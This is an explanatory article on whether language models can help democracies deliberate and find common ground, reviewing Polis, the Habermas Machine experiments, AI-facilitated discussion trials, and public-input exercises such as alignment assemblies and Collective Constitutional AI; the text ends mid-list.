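# The case that AI can help democracies find common ground

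## The claim and the people who make it

Since the early 2020s, a loose group of researchers and civic technologists has argued that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help large numbers of people deliberate about politics and find positions they can share. In deliberation, people give reasons and consider those of others before making a collective decision. This gives them a chance to change their minds, whereas a poll or an election records what they already think.

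The strongest form of the argument starts from the success of human deliberation in small groups. Ordinary people who get balanced evidence, a fair hearing and enough time learn a good deal about an issue, soften their views and think less badly of their opponents. But somebody has to find the participants, pay them, rent the hall and train the facilitators, so only a few hundred people at a time benefit. Language models can read, summarise and answer any number of people at once. If they took over the facilitators' work, the main limit on the size of the conversation would disappear.

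Enríquez, Pei and Pentland make the case in full in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). They want models to prompt people to reflect when they first encounter a contentious topic, to summarise and cluster thousands of contributions, and to keep the discussion civil and make sure everyone gets a fair share of it. For each of these tasks, adding a participant takes a little computing time, and the price of model output of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

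Speed matters as well as size. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) opens with the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, which experts, patients and advocates rewrote through repeated public consultation. The new formula, which weighs ten variables, won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

However, AI reduces the organiser's work but not the participant's. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with AI mediators, human attention still limits participation. As a remedy, it describes a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support citizens without replacing them, because they think the value of deliberation lies in the slow work of understanding other people. That seems right, but it means cheap models alone will not produce mass deliberation, since millions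 of people would still have to want to spend an evening discussing a subject like pension policy.

### Fishkin's trilemma

The usual benchmark is the citizens' assembly. Organisers pick residents, typically 50 to 200, by stratified lottery so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and region. The members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a related format, the Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive briefing materials and join moderated discussions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the usual size of a Deliberative Poll at 200 to 500 participants.

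Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, traces the idea to fourth-century Athens, where a decree of the open Assembly could become law only after a randomly selected panel had spent a day hearing the arguments. He also explains that a small panel can represent a large country because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on the size of the sample, not of the population. The precision of a small panel is still modest. For a simple random sample of n people and an evenly split question, the 95% margin of error is about 1/√n, or 14 percentage points for 50 people and 7 for 200.

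Fishkin's trilemma is the claim that mass participation, political equality and real deliberation are hard to achieve together. A mass vote lets everyone take part and counts every ballot equally, but it gives up deliberation, since one voter among millions has little reason to study the question. An open online forum lets anyone join and argue, but it gives up equality, because participants are self-selected and the organised or persistent ones do most of the talking. A citizens' assembly allows deliberation and maintains equality by choosing its members by lottery, but it gives up mass participation because nearly everyone is left out.

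Deliberation by a sample of citizens raises a problem of legitimacy for everyone else. A decision or process is legitimate when the people affected have reason to accept it even if they disagree with the result. In 2011 a Deliberative Poll in Japan considered a plan to privatise the state pension. Support fell from 69% before the discussions to 29% afterwards, once participants had thought about carrying the investment risk themselves. A supporter of the plan who was not in the sample might well have kept her view if she had taken part, and she has not had the weekend of discussion that changed the others' minds, so it is unclear why she should defer to them. Much of the appeal of the AI proposal is that nobody would have to defer if everybody could take part. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a similar remedy without AI, a national holiday called Deliberation Day on which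 the state would pay citizens to discuss the issues in local groups. Critics objected to the cost, and Fishkin's colleagues at Stanford have since built an automated moderator for small online groups.

The evidence on human-run assemblies is mixed. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which participants gained knowledge, moderated their views and became less hostile to the other side, with the drop in hostility lasting. Several of those studies are by Fishkin and his collaborators, who also design the events. Tessler and colleagues warn that groups with more time and better organisation can take more than their share of places. A good discussion among participants also doesn't reliably persuade the wider public. Ireland's assembly preceded the 2018 referendum that lifted the country's abortion ban, but assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario recommended new voting systems in the 2000s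 and neither province adopted one.

This evidence also comes from a different setting than the one the AI proposals describe. Assembly members talk to each other, often over several weekends. An AI mediator is a language model that takes in each participant's views and proposes text the group might accept, so participants may never talk to each other at all. Tessler and colleagues concede that this can mean less trust, empathy and reciprocity, and they leave open whether an agreement needs those things to last. If it does, AI mediation will not necessarily bring the same gains as assemblies.

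### What counts as common ground

AI mediators look for common ground, a term from the philosophy of language. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines it in terms of acceptance. People accept a proposition when they treat it as true for some reason. The simplest reason is that they believe it, but they can also presume someone innocent for the sake of fairness or grant a point for the sake of argument. A proposition is common ground when everyone in the group accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, believes that everyone accepts it, believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

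The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) contrasts two people who get the same news in separate emails with two who get it in one joint message. Both pairs have the information, but it is common ground only for the second pair, because each person knows that the other has it too. An unpublished opinion poll resembles the separate emails, while a statement sent back to the whole group with its level of support is closer to the joint message.

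Suppose ten neighbours disagree about closing their high street to cars. If six want it closed, that is the majority opinion. Closing it only on Sundays would be a compromise, because each side gives something up and perhaps nobody thinks it the best plan. Consensus would mean that all ten came to favour the same plan. Common ground might be the statement that the street is dangerous for children, that the shops need customers who drive, and that any plan has to deal with both. A shopkeeper who privately doubts the danger can leave that claim unchallenged so that the discussion can continue.

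Tessler and colleagues allow common ground to take several forms, from a list of what the group agrees and disagrees on to a declaration of shared values that begins "We believe". The second form doesn't quite fit the definition, because "we believe" implies more than acceptance. It also makes results harder to interpret. A group statement is the text a mediator writes to express what a group can jointly endorse. People may rate one highly because it has persuaded them, because it is a fair place to start, or because it is too vague to object to, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

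### Polis

Several of the later projects build on Polis, an online tool that predates modern language models. Its development began in 2012. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, Polis's designers were thinking of the Iranian protests of 2009–10 and Occupy Wall Street.

An organiser sets a topic. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by other people. They cannot reply to one another, and replies are where quarrels usually start. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then compresses the table into a map that places people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into opinion groups. It does not use the wording of the statements to form the groups.

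Polis then scores each statement for group-aware consensus by multiplying its estimated rates of agreement in each opinion group. If A of the N voters in a group agreed with a statement, the estimate for that group is (A + 1)/(N + 2), a correction that stops a statement with only two or three votes from scoring close to 0 or 1. Suppose 900 participants fall into one group and 100 into another. A statement with 90% agreement in the large group and 20% in the small one has 83% support overall but scores only about 0.18. A statement with 70% in both groups has less support overall but scores about 0.49. Megill, Barry and Small (2022), in *“Coherent Mode” for the World's Public Square*, class this as a "bridging" method because it favours statements that hold up across a divide. It protects a minority that takes part but can't help people who never log on, so the forum's problem with equality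 remains.

The best-known early use was in Taiwan, where civic technologists began running Polis in 2015 as part of a consultation process called vTaiwan, most famously on how to regulate Uber. They looked for statements with broad agreement and, according to the Collective Intelligence Project, used them as a basis for complex legislation. The developers made the code open source in 2016 at the Taiwanese government's request. By 2023, organisers had used the tool in thousands of conversations tied to policy, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023).

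In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) conclude from this record that deliberation can grow beyond in-person meetings. Most of them worked on the tool, and their conclusion is slightly too strong. Large crowds have used Polis to map their opinions and find statements that people in different groups support. But a participant can vote on fifty statements without giving a reason or responding to anyone else's. Tessler and colleagues make much the same complaint, and the hope is that language models can work with the reasons as well as the votes.

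### Two aims

People in this field often conflate using AI to help citizens deliberate about politics with using deliberation to decide how AI should behave. Either can be done without the other. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to rule on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. That assembly could do its work without using AI. An AI mediator, in turn, could be used only on questions unrelated to AI, such as bus routes. Success at one aim is also weak evidence of success at the other. A model may write statements that people like, but AI companies may still have no reason to obey them.

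The five main projects divide as follows.

- The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's experimental AI mediator, serves the first aim.
- Alignment assemblies, the Collective Intelligence Project's public-input processes on the behaviour and governance of AI, serve the second.
- Democratic Inputs to AI, an OpenAI grant programme, serves both, since it asked how AI should behave and paid for new tools to find out.
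- Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public helped to write, serves the second.
- Talk to the City, the AI Objectives Institute's tool for summarising thousands of opinions, mainly serves the first.

Michael Henry Tessler and Christopher Summerfield, who worked on the Habermas Machine, put their case in Fishkin's terms and hedge it heavily. Their experiments used groups of up to five. To reach 1,000 residents, they suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. A mediator would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. When they proposed this, nobody had shown that it works. One advantage is that people could inspect the statements at every level, whereas a single summary of 1,000 opinions is very hard to check. They would also let participants see and correct the model's predictions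 of their preferences. This partly answers an objection from the critic Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, that people lose their autonomy in a deliberation when they cannot contest how it represents them.

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang make a broader argument. They launched the Collective Intelligence Project with Jasmine Wang in 2023, and its founding paper describes a trilemma unrelated to Fishkin's. They argue that societies facing a powerful new technology tend to assume they must give up progress, participation or safety. Free-market acceleration gives up safety, rule by a trusted few gives up participation, and slowing all technology gives up progress. The founders want better ways of making collective decisions, so that societies need not assume this trade-off in advance. The first step is "value elicitation", or finding out and combining what large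 groups of people want, and they regard national elections as too crude for this. Their diagnosis is the weak point, because they treat climate change and pandemics as failures of collective decision-making, when governments often know what the public wants and have other reasons for not doing it. They partly acknowledge this in their second step, which is to rebuild the institutions that fund and own new technology so that somebody can act on what people want.

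Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, talks more about healing divided societies than about measuring their values. *AI Referees Can Help* (Tang, 2026) proposes public AI "referees" that would turn online arguments away from whose side people are on and towards what is actually happening. Tang also discusses measuring values in an interview with Frazier (2026), *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*.

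The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, directly combines the two aims. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, the institute's Deger Turan and their colleagues hope for a loop in which better AI improves public deliberation and better deliberation steers AI. They want both powerful institutions and AI systems to aim for the "will of humanity", which they picture as a table of considered preferences with a row for every person. They take no firm position on which rule should turn this table into a decision. Counting supporters, multiplying support across groups as Polis does, and giving most weight to the unhappiest dissenter can each produce a different winner from the same preferences, and no language model can settle which rule is fair.

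## Controlled experiments with AI mediators

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, which they report in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. In practice, they modeled it on a caucus mediator, who talks to each party in private and then proposes something they might all accept.

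### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
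4. The software holds an election with these predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get a small set of winners.
5. The members rank this small set themselves, and the statement that does best goes back to the group.
6. Each member writes a private critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

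All this takes about 15 minutes per question.

The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs (this person preferred one statement to another) and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such comparisons into scores. The reward model scores each statement for a given person using only what she has written. If two statements have scores a and b, the probability that she prefers the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

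The voting rule has to handle near-duplicates, because a language model that drafts 16 statements may write much the same thing several times. Suppose two of the five members rank statement A first. The other three prefer statement B, but the model has drafted it in three slightly different wordings, and each of them ranks a different one first. If only first choices count, A wins with two votes, against one for each version of B. But all three rank every version of B above A, so each version would beat A by 3 to 2 in a head-to-head vote.

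The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other statement wins. If none does because the results run in a circle, the method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain by its narrowest win. Statement A wins none of its pairings, so it can't be chosen, however many copies of statement B the model writes. Voting theorists call this resistance to copies independence of clones.

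The system counts every predicted vote equally, but some predictions may be less accurate than others. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The votes predicted for those people would then misrepresent their views. This risk matters because the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the statements' high ratings.

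Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The researchers' specially trained system did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, and they expected that training a larger model the same way would improve the results. The experiments may therefore understate what a mediator built on a current model could do.

### The comparison with human mediators

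To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus for each one the group preferred. The other members then compared the human mediator's statement with the machine's. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

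This is a small advantage over beginners, since the mediators were ordinary participants with brief training, and the researchers describe them as nonprofessional. The experiment also had no critique round, so mediators could not hear objections and revise their statements, which is a large part of what mediators do. Length may also have helped the machine, whose statements averaged 126 words against 105 for the humans', but participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

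The evidence on fairness is weaker than the paper's opening summary suggests. The researchers write there that outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for "perceived fairness", among other things. In the detailed results, 155 outside raters found the statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The raters also thought the machine's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion, which is the closest thing to a fairness result.

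The researchers put more weight on the machine's speed than on any claim that it mediates better than people. It writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. In an exploratory analysis, they also found that views converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. If that holds up, much of the benefit comes from the procedure, whoever drafts the text, and the main reason to use a machine is that it is faster and cheaper.

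The critique round seems to help. In three further sets of experiments, with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a text just because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine produced some of the new statements without using them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

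### Whether groups became less divided

Participants also rated their own position on each issue before and after the session. The researchers used these ratings to calculate an agreement index, the gap between the percentages of the group on each side. A group that splits 4 to 1 has 80% on one side and 20% on the other, so it scores 60. A 3 to 2 split scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100.

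The index rose by about 8 points on average. One person in a group of five switching to the majority side raises that group's score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set of experiments and by similar amounts in the other two. The index doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so a move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as much as a complete change of mind.

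Participants' reports suggest that many accepted the group statement without changing their minds. In 60% of cases they said their view had not changed, and in 30% that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two thirds of cases they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original written opinion did. Perhaps the statement was just better written, or perhaps it included points they were willing to accept.

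Tessler and colleagues had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change. This is good evidence that reading other people's opinions is not enough to explain the convergence seen with mediation. But the researchers' summary describes these participants as having "directly exchanged views, unmediated", which goes too far because they could not reply to each other. None of the experiments compared the Habermas Machine with an ordinary conversation.

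A consensus tool might also simply repeat the majority's view. To check, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. For each question, they drew a line from "disagree" to "agree" in this space and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. They then calculated the mix of majority and minority opinions that would produce each group statement's position. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, matching the minority's average 29% share of a group, and 0.36 in the revised statements, after dissenters had sent in their critiques.

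The measure is rough, because the position of people's texts on this line accounts for only about 41% of the variation in their own ratings of the issue. While the text moved towards the minority, opinion moved on balance towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority side in 20% to 26%.

### The virtual assembly

Most of these participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in spring 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion across the groups shifted in one direction.

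| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change was not statistically significant. The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three positions. With nine questions, a marginal result or two could be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group that thought about the same questions for three weeks without the machine.

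The shift on asylum turned a minority into a narrow majority, so it matters whether the machine pushed people that way. The researchers checked whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreement, and they found no significant link. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a subtler bias, such as statements that make a better case for one side than the other.

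The assembly also left out the stage in which members of a real assembly hear from experts. The Habermas Machine can't fill this gap because it doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They say that any real use should be part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants. Real use would also give people a reason to manipulate the result. In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues point out that the system assumes opinions are sincere, and that people who use it repeatedly may learn how to manipulate it. These experiments offer little evidence on whether people would do so, because nothing important depended on the statements.

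### Is it deliberation?

Several critics argue that the Habermas Machine doesn't support deliberation, because participants never answer one another. The political theorist Palomo Hernández makes this argument most fully in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025). Participants write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. On this account, deliberation is how people work out what they want, whereas the machine takes their preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them.

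Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers have misread Habermas. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and any result remains open to challenge. A machine built to produce agreement turns this openness into a required output. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), shares some of these doubts about the kind of agreement the machine produces, though he thinks AI can be useful to deliberation. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), treat the machine as an example of a wider habit of looking to technology to fix political problems.

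Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the ethics of technology, is more concerned with relationships. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he imagines citizens in separate pods who make policy by talking only to the machine. He argues that people learn to respect and understand each other through friction, and he objects that the experiments did not measure respect, trust or empathy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which sets out a framework for judging how democratic a process is, is more favorable. It credits the critique rounds with moving people past their first opinions, but calls the result "a very controlled form of deliberation".

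The designers, Tessler and colleagues, reply in their follow-up that privacy may make people more honest, because nobody can judge them for what they write. They add that a group statement can record disagreements and is only a proposal, which people can revise or reject. They also cite surveys from the original experiments, in which participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome, often said they had learned about other views, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

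This reply answers the charge of compulsory agreement fairly well. The design allows a statement that the group shares an aim but disagrees about the cost. But the machine selects the drafts that its reward model predicts members will rank highest, so members will see a frank account of a disagreement only if the model predicts that they will like it.

The reply does less to answer the complaint that participants don't exchange arguments. They read other people's reasons only in the machine's paraphrase and can't ask what anyone meant. A critique from the minority may change the text without anyone in the majority having to respond to it. Palomo Hernández concludes that when participants change their minds, it must be because the machine imposed an agreement and not because they exchanged arguments. That seems too strong, because the statements contain reasons that participants may find convincing.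 Participants may also simply be moving towards what looks like the group's view. An experiment that gave some groups the same statements with the reasons removed would help to distinguish these two explanations.

These participants gave reasons, considered other people's reasons indirectly, and had no decision to make, so their task was closer to drafting a joint text than to sitting in a citizens' assembly.

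### Trials in which people talk to each other

Sætra prefers AI that supports human discussion to AI that replaces it. Three later trials tested something like this. In each, groups of three strangers talked in a live text chat, and the AI either helped run the discussion or prepared people for it.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people to divide real money among charities. Each group had five minutes to discuss three charities at a time, and members recorded their preferred split before and after. In the larger of the two experiments, each group had one round with no facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as hasty agreement. Neither AI significantly increased consensus. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final donations,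 and the median consensus score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100, which left little room for improvement.

The AI did affect where the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising AI, and 5.5 points less with the other, than with no facilitator. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the AI made members' unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although turns were no more evenly shared. This mismatch is a reason for caution about the Habermas Machine too, because its 56% result also measures what participants liked.

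A trial in which groups had to find a right answer gave a more encouraging result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member saw some facts that everybody had and some that nobody else had, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate. The groups could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew, which groups are notoriously bad at. The AI, which did not know the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be settling too early.

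Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) both when the AI wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. A group's choice counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were also more likely to be unanimous, so some of the gain may come from winning over a last dissenter. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether such help would work when there is no correct answer. The result is more relevant to the factual part of many political questions, such as what a policy would cost, than to whether the policy is worth the cost.

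*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to the critics' concerns. Before discussing a policy such as work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, some of the 1,173 participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

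The researchers then scored the discussions on an index of qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that used the chatbot scored above the typical group that watched the video. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it would be most useful. The researchers used the model behind the chatbot to score the discussions, so its scores may have favoured a style of argument that the chatbot's questions encouraged. They checked samples of these scores against another model and against human judgement.

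Li and colleagues also measured some of what Sætra had found missing. After the chatbot session, participants reported slightly more empathy for their opponents than those who had reflected alone. Most such differences faded by the end of the group discussion, and opinions changed by about the same total amount in all three conditions. The researchers suspect that the chatbot let people experience some deliberation early, and that the others caught up once they started talking to each other.

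## Public-input exercises on how AI should behave

In 2023, several organisations began running exercises that asked the public what rules AI systems should follow. The organisers or their partners could act on the answers, unlike in the Habermas Machine experiments. The Collective Intelligence Project called its versions alignment assemblies, but they had little in common with citizens' assemblies, since most participants voted on short statements online, sometimes added their own, and never spoke to each other.

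### The alignment assemblies of 2023

The first pilot gathered views on generative AI and democracy from people involved in the Summit for Democracy, a White House event. *Alignment Assemblies*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, lists four other pilots, each with a partner that might use the results.

| Partner | Question | What the partner did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Which risks of language models does the US public want to measure and reduce? | Met six participants and wrote a reply |
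| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | How should government policy respond to generative AI? | Held workshops and planned to inform policymakers |
| Anthropic | What principles should AI follow? | Trained a research model on the answers |
| Creative Commons | How should it respond when AI companies train on openly licensed work? | Published the results and helped to run a second assembly |

The Collective Intelligence Project expected Taiwan to incorporate the results into policy within a year. Its partner, the Ministry of Digital Affairs, was more cautious. In *Alignment Assemblies*, the ministry wrote that it hoped to give policymakers useful information while the government drafted an AI Basic Act. The ministry held its workshops in August and September 2023, according to a transcript on archive.tw.

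*What does the CC Community Think about Regulating Generative AI?* reports on a small Creative Commons exercise in which 25 people cast 604 votes on 33 statements. Polis sorted the participants into three opinion groups, the smallest of which had four people. Everyone rejected the idea that Creative Commons should stay out of AI policy, but they had all chosen to attend a session about AI policy. Creative Commons acknowledged that the sample was too small to represent its community, and helped organise a six-week follow-up in early 2024, Open Future's *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons*.

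The exercise with OpenAI was much larger. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023), 1,000 Americans, who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, took part over two weeks in June 2023. They chose between pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including all of the top five, and the organisers wrote the rest. The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. Sufficient regulation came second with 66. The lowest-ranked statement was a call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild".

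The organisers concluded that people "categorically reject" a Wild West approach to AI. The method can't quite show this, because a statement may also come last if people just care more about the others. Anthropic (2026) provides better evidence because it asked people directly. In its survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI.

The exercise was meant to find risks for which researchers could develop evaluations, or tests of a model's behaviour. Andresen (2023) reports in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* that Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project doubted that the public could design such tests. The organisers therefore asked people what worried them and left the design to experts. But participants ranked oversight, understanding and governance above every specific risk, and a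 test of a model can't provide those. The moderators also removed a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI", because they could not act on it. Removing it makes sense for a list of possible tests, but the statement is also an answer to the question of how to make AI safe.

OpenAI had agreed only to consider the results and respond. In its reply, it accepted that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation, described work it was already doing, and said it would support research in line with the recommendations. It did not commit to any particular test or deadline.

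### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people and prioritized better methods over the answers they produced. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries.

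One of the winning projects, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. They ran it once for each topic, recruiting 250 to 300 Americans, who learned about the topic, answered questions in their own words, and voted on a sample of each other's answers. Software estimated the missing votes and scored each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. An answer with 80% support among Democrats and 55% among Republicans could score no more than 55%.

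GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into draft rules. The researchers chose which drafts to keep, experts suggested revisions, and a second group of 250 to 300 people gave feedback. Finally, 1,000 people voted on the result. Each run took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000 in recruitment, whereas a citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

Overall support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars. All three had at least 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. This is a good result for a topic like vaccines, but the guidelines covered how an AI assistant should behave and didn't settle the underlying dispute. Under one guideline, the assistant should trust medical journals over drug companies when the two conflict, which people on either side of the vaccine mandate debate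 can accept. The final vote also covered only one set of guidelines, so it doesn't show that the process produced better rules than OpenAI's staff would have written.

The scoring can also miss a minority that doesn't belong to any one demographic group. OpenAI reports that every session included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and that the majority outvoted them. If such people are scattered across parties and age groups, a high score in every demographic group doesn't protect them.

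Another project, *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), keeps disagreements visible by producing several statements that together represent a group. Suppose nine people want three statements on whether chatbots should give medical advice, and six are in favour while three are opposed. The three most popular statements may all be in favour. The project's method instead has each statement represent a third of the group, or three people.

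1. It looks for the statement whose third-highest rating is as high as possible, which means that at least three people like it a lot.
2. It assigns that statement to the three people who like it most and sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the remaining six people, and then with the last three.

If people like only statements from their own side, the result is two statements in favour and one against.

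The researchers proved that this procedure satisfies balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, each statement represents about n/k people. The condition is violated if n/k or more people would all give some other statement at least a certain rating, but each rates their assigned statement below that level. In the example n/k is 3, so the three opponents are just enough people for the condition to apply, and three statements in favour would violate it. The guarantee is limited, because it is met as soon as one of the three has a good enough statement, and it does not protect a group of two.

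The proof also assumes that the language model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on people's opinions about abortion, its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves that a weaker version of the guarantee holds despite such errors. In a pilot on abortion policy with 100 Americans and five statements, 84 people felt well represented. This is encouraging for the method, although the pilot was not about how AI should behave.

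The ten teams also ran into problems that better mathematics won't fix. Many found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. OpenAI suggested looking for values that are harder to change, or repeating the exercises often enough to track real shifts. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behave. This could have inflated support for the Collective Dialogues guidelines, since Konya and colleagues also recruited online.

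Most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access or little experience of technology. The tools also didn't always work well for the people the teams did reach. A team from Rappler, a Filipino news organisation, held discussions online and in person, but speech-recognition software had trouble transcribing Tagalog and other major languages of the Philippines.

### Collective Constitutional AI

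Only the alignment assembly with Anthropic ended with a trained model. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses a written set of principles called a constitution. A grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices help train the final model. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for Claude, its chatbot, but for this project the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write one.

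Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not fulfil, leaving 275.

The researchers chose among these using group-aware consensus, the Polis score that multiplies agreement across opinion groups. There were two groups. If group A contained 80% of the voters, a statement with 95% agreement in group A and 40% in group B would have 84% support overall but score only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 86% agreement in both groups would have 86% support overall and score 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

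The same cut-off is stricter when Polis divides people into more groups. With two groups, a statement passes if about 85% of each group agrees. If Polis had found three groups, a statement with 86% agreement in each would have scored 0.64 and failed.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* includes a long list of the choices the researchers had to make. The most important were these.

- They accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because participants in earlier pilots had been confused. They expected little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but their test was harder to pass than that.
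- They wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution.
- They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. Nothing about a score of 0.723 makes it the right level of agreement.
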